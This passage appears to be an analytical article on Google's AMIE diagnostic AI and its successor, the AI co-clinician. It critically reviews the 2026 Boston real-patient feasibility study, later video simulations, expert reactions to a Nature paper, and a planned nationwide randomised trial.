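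The paper defines supervision precisely, setting out what the AI may tell the patient, what the doctor sees and who decides, but it gives no such definition of assisting. Palepu's "semi-autonomous" describes the July design better than "assisting" does, because the AI conducts the interview, works out the diagnosis and writes the first draft, which the doctor then checks. One could still call g-AMIE an assistant in the ordinary sense, since a physician assistant also interviews patients and proposes a plan. But most people who hear that an AI assists doctors will probably imagine a doctor working through a case and asking the software for ideas, as clinicians did in Google's earlier study of difficult published cases.

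The difference affects what Google has to prove. If a doctor uses AMIE for ideas, researchers mainly need to measure whether the doctor diagnoses better with it than without it. If AMIE does the interview and a doctor signs off later, they also need to measure how often the doctor catches serious errors and how long a patient with an urgent problem waits before anyone reviews the case. Google's later study with real patients could not show how long that wait would be because, according to Google Research, a doctor watched the chats live by video call, ready to step in.

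## 2026: real patients, the AI co-clinician and outside reactions

On 11 March 2026, Mike Schaekermann, a research lead at Google Research, and Karthikesalingam reported in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that AMIE had interviewed 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, and that the doctors watching never had to stop a chat. They wrote that using AMIE under supervision was feasible and "conversationally safe". The study is good evidence that supervised use was feasible, but it was too small and too selective to establish that such use is safe.

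### How the Boston study worked

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study in full. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and Karthikesalingam jointly led it with four others. The patients had booked an urgent appointment about a single new problem, and clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care. Up to five days before the appointment, they chatted with AMIE by text on a laptop or desktop computer.

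The doctor watching each chat kept their own camera off and had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or someone else
- the AI was causing the patient significant distress
- the doctor saw potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

Afterwards the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to whoever was going to see the patient.

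AMIE also told patients what might be wrong with them, which the guardrailed version of 2025 could not do. It presented these diagnoses as possibilities to discuss with their doctor.

This version of AMIE was Gemini 2.5, Google's general-purpose model, with detailed instructions for each phase of the interview. It had no additional medical training, unlike the version that Google had trained on simulated consultations. After 50 patients the chats had become slow, so the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Flash version. Brodeur and colleagues expected the switch to make AMIE only minimally worse.

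### What no stops in 100 chats can show

If every chat had the same 3% chance of needing a stop, the chance that 100 chats in a row needed none would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. About 3% is therefore the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. Lower rates are consistent with the result. If the true rate were 1%, a study of this size would still have no stops more than a third of the time.

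The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. At a rate of 3%, about 43 of those patients would have had a chat that a doctor needed to stop. For each version of Gemini taken separately, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, since each had only 50 chats, none of which were stopped.

This calculation assumes that future patients will be like the ones in the study, which is doubtful. The team excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose main language was not English. It also excluded two people who had already started a chat, because one turned out to want to discuss a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem, instead of the problems they had booked for. A clinic using AMIE routinely would have to deal with such patients.

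None of the patients needed to go to an emergency department either. Google Research has said its work with the Boston hospital explores how AMIE could flag urgent symptoms. Flagging them may be the most important thing for such a system to get right, but Brodeur and colleagues say it has not yet been studied in real patients.

The number of corrections is more informative than the number of stops. The preprint lists three occasions on which the supervising doctor stepped in with a remark:

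- One doctor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.
- A third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

The first two concerned safety, though neither met the criteria for a stop. After the peer-reviewed version came out, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that the doctors had corrected or added to as many as six chats and had noted one made-up statement. Six would be roughly one chat in 17, which is respectable for a first trial but not a good reason to remove the doctor.

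### Diagnoses, plans and trust

Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to attend their appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%) and at the top in 55 (56%), counting very close suggestions as matches.

In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement because no diagnostic test had confirmed it. The clinic had sent AMIE's list to the clinicians before they saw the patients, which may have influenced the diagnoses AMIE was later marked against. AMIE was somewhat less accurate in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference and still describe its accuracy there as high. Those cases are better evidence, because AMIE's list is less likely to have influenced a test result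 than a clinician's judgement.

Eight internists, all co-authors of the study, also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam write that this was to be expected, since AMIE could not see the patient's records or examine anyone. That probably explains much of the difference, but Brodeur and colleagues also concede that AMIE needs more work on cost and practicality.

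The clinicians had AMIE's transcript, so the study compared AMIE alone with clinicians who had AMIE's help. It therefore can't show whether AMIE matches a clinician working without it, or whether the transcript improved care.

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits. They had not had a chance to read the transcript before 16 of these, and they found it helpful for preparing in 33 of the other 44. Some compared AMIE's notes to the work of a third-year medical student, while the supervisors put AMIE at the level of a resident, a qualified doctor still in training.

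According to the March post, "patients' trust in AI increased" after the chat. This comes from a questionnaire on general attitudes to AI, which patients filled in after a doctor had talked to them and corrected any errors. That conversation may have reassured them. When the team asked about AMIE itself, fewer than half of the patients thought it would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. The post omits this result, one of the few that were worse with real patients than with actors.

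The post is otherwise candid about the study's limits: it took place at a single centre, used only text, did not fully explore how literacy and experience with chatbots affect the conversation, and can't support numerical claims about benefit because it had no control group. The preprint adds that people may behave differently when they know a doctor is watching. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and Adam Rodman, who co-led it, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of that time.

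The Lancet published the study in October, and Schaekermann (2026) announced it on the 8th in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The evidence for the title's claim is limited. In the preprint, it comes mainly from interviews with 20 patients and with the ten clinicians who saw the most study patients. The clinicians said that patients arrived better prepared and that rapport came more quickly, but some patients were interviewed straight after the chat, before they had seen the clinician.

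### The AI co-clinician

On 30 April Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and their colleague Pushmeet Kohli introduced a successor to AMIE in Google DeepMind's *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (2026). They hypothesise that health care is moving towards "triadic care", in which AI agents help patients "under the clinical authority of their physician".

The post describes supervision less precisely than the 2025 design, which specified what the AI could say before a doctor approved the case. It says that doctors keep "judgment and control" but not when they check the AI's work. During a consultation, one software agent, the Talker, speaks with the patient, while a second, the Planner, provides the immediate check by following the conversation and keeping the Talker within safe limits.

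The team first tested the system as a reference tool for doctors on 98 realistic primary care questions, and the system made a critical error on one. In a blind comparison, doctors preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search by 63 to 30, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. The two were nearly tied on multiple-choice questions about medicines, at 73.3% and 72.7%. The AI co-clinician had a clearer lead, 95.0% to 90.9%, on open-ended questions, the kind doctors usually ask.

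The test with simulated patients was harder, because the system had to watch and listen. For *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 cases that a doctor could not solve from words alone. In one, the patient was using an inhaler wrongly. In another, the doctor had to guide the patient through shoulder movements to find a torn tendon. Ten hospital residents played the patients in 120 video visits, divided among the AI co-clinician, a version of it without the Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and three primary care physicians.

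The PCPs did better overall. The Decoder reports that they led in all seven areas of the consultation, with the largest gaps in spotting warning signs and guiding physical examinations. Shah and colleagues, however, describe the AI as equal to the PCPs on triage. The AI matched or beat the PCPs on 68 of 140 individual criteria.

That last figure is less precise than it sounds, and the overall ranking is more reliable. The figure includes ties, and the human side consisted of three people. Residents acted out half of the cases once with each kind of interviewer and the other half twice, so any criterion that applied to a single case was judged on one or two visits per side.

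The Decoder quoted Karthikesalingam as saying of the project, "While it's early days, the promise is clear." This is vague but fair, since the inhaler and shoulder cases show abilities that AMIE lacked in text. The signed post is more useful because it says outright that the doctors did better and where. It concludes that such systems are for now best used to support practitioners.

The weakness on warning signs is especially awkward for triadic care. A doctor who reviews a case later can correct a poor diagnosis from the facts in the record. But if the AI never asked a patient with back pain about fever, the doctor has to notice the gap and contact the patient again.

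By August, doctors no longer led, though this was in a different simulation. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AMIE live video and added a third agent that keeps a running record of what it sees and hears. Karthikesalingam is not a co-author.

| | Shah and colleagues, April | Nagda and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 | 100 |
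| PCPs holding consultations | 3 | 10 |
| People playing patients | 10 residents | 15 professional actors |
| Overall result | PCPs better | AI on par or better on clinical skills |

The cases and scoring differed, so the two results can't be compared to measure progress over the four months. PCPs in the August study had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face, but the actors still preferred the PCPs for rapport. AMIE continued to have trouble with precise anatomy, subtle emotion and fast movements.

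Even so, the April post's argument for a supporting role for AI now needs a different basis, because it relied on doctors having done better in a simulation, and in a later simulation they did not. The better reasons for keeping a doctor in charge are that neither study involved real patients and that someone has to be accountable for the care.

### Reactions to the June paper in Nature

On 17 June, Nature published a study by Valentin Liévin and colleagues at Google on how AMIE manages disease over several visits. It used the same format as the 2024 examination, with cases from five medical specialties. AMIE looked up clinical guidelines and based its plans on them. Assessors who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans about as good as the doctors' overall, and closer to the guidelines.

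In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, praised the design but called the comparison "somewhat asymmetric" because the scoring rewards agreement with those guidelines, which AMIE was built to follow and doctors are freer to depart from. She added that many of AMIE's gains were in how precise and complete its plans were, rather than whether they were correct.

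The Boston results fit her argument. A plan can be complete and supported by guidelines yet still include tests that a doctor who knows the patient would skip. The internists there found AMIE's plans less practical and less cost-effective, although that version of AMIE was set up differently.

Alfonso Valencia, director of life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, objected that AMIE's code is closed. He said this makes independent evaluation impossible and that AMIE therefore "is not something we can ultimately rely on". He contrasted it with MIRA, an open-source system for hospital care described in a Nature paper published the same day. Google says in the Boston preprint that it is keeping the code closed because the code relies on internal infrastructure and because using such a system without monitoring could be dangerous.

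The danger is real, but it doesn't justify excluding independent testers. Google could give them supervised access without releasing any code, which would address most of Valencia's objection.

Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at the University of Oxford, raised a common objection to testing with scripted actors and added that real patients may not realise that something is a symptom. The Boston study partly addresses this concern, since AMIE did well with people describing their own complaints. But the team excluded mental health complaints, so the results do not cover psychiatry, the field Oliver singled out. The study also tested a single interview before an appointment, not treatment over several visits.

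The simulated consultations in the June paper, which used actors as patients, came before the Boston study with real patients. Google posted the paper's preprint in March 2025, a month before the Boston study began, and Brodeur and colleagues list the multi-visit simulations among AMIE's earlier studies. Oliver also dated the experiments to roughly two years before publication. Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield, noted that real patients had already exposed a weakness in AMIE's plans, but he got the order wrong when he said that the new paper "goes back to a fully simulated setting".

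Xing makes a stronger argument when he says that readers should weigh the June result against the Boston one, which is newer and involved real patients. He also noted that general-purpose models scored about as well as AMIE on one of the paper's benchmarks, and suggested that AMIE's advantage may come more from general progress in AI than from Google's medical work on it. The Boston version supports this suggestion, since it had no special medical training. But in the April video study, the AI co-clinician did far better with its Planner than without it, which is evidence that the design around the model can matter a great deal.

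Jacko and Xing declared no conflicts of interest. Oliver has received consultancy fees from Google DeepMind for other work and leads a study of conversational AI in psychiatry in which the company is a partner. His comment was among the friendlier ones. He called the two papers a "promising and safe first step", but also made specific criticisms similar to those of other commentators. The Science Media Centre gives no declaration for Valencia, who commented through its Spanish counterpart.

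### The randomised study

The March post and most of the outside commentators call for larger studies with real patients. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced one on 3 February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The study, planned with the American health care provider Included Health, will recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare conversational AI with standard practice in remote care. It still needed approval from an ethics board in February, but had received it by the time of a later Google Research post.

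Schaekermann and Chen say the study will examine how well the AI manages patient interactions, and that their research programme is gathering data on safety, usefulness and the experience of patients and clinicians. They do not give a sample size or name a main outcome. Given the Boston results, it would be useful to count tests and follow-up visits per patient. A control group would show whether AMIE's less economical plans lead to more tests and visits, or whether doctors ignore the extra suggestions.

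Safety will be harder to measure because serious harm is rare in non-urgent care. By the same calculation used for the Boston chats, ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients in the AI group with no cases of serious harm.
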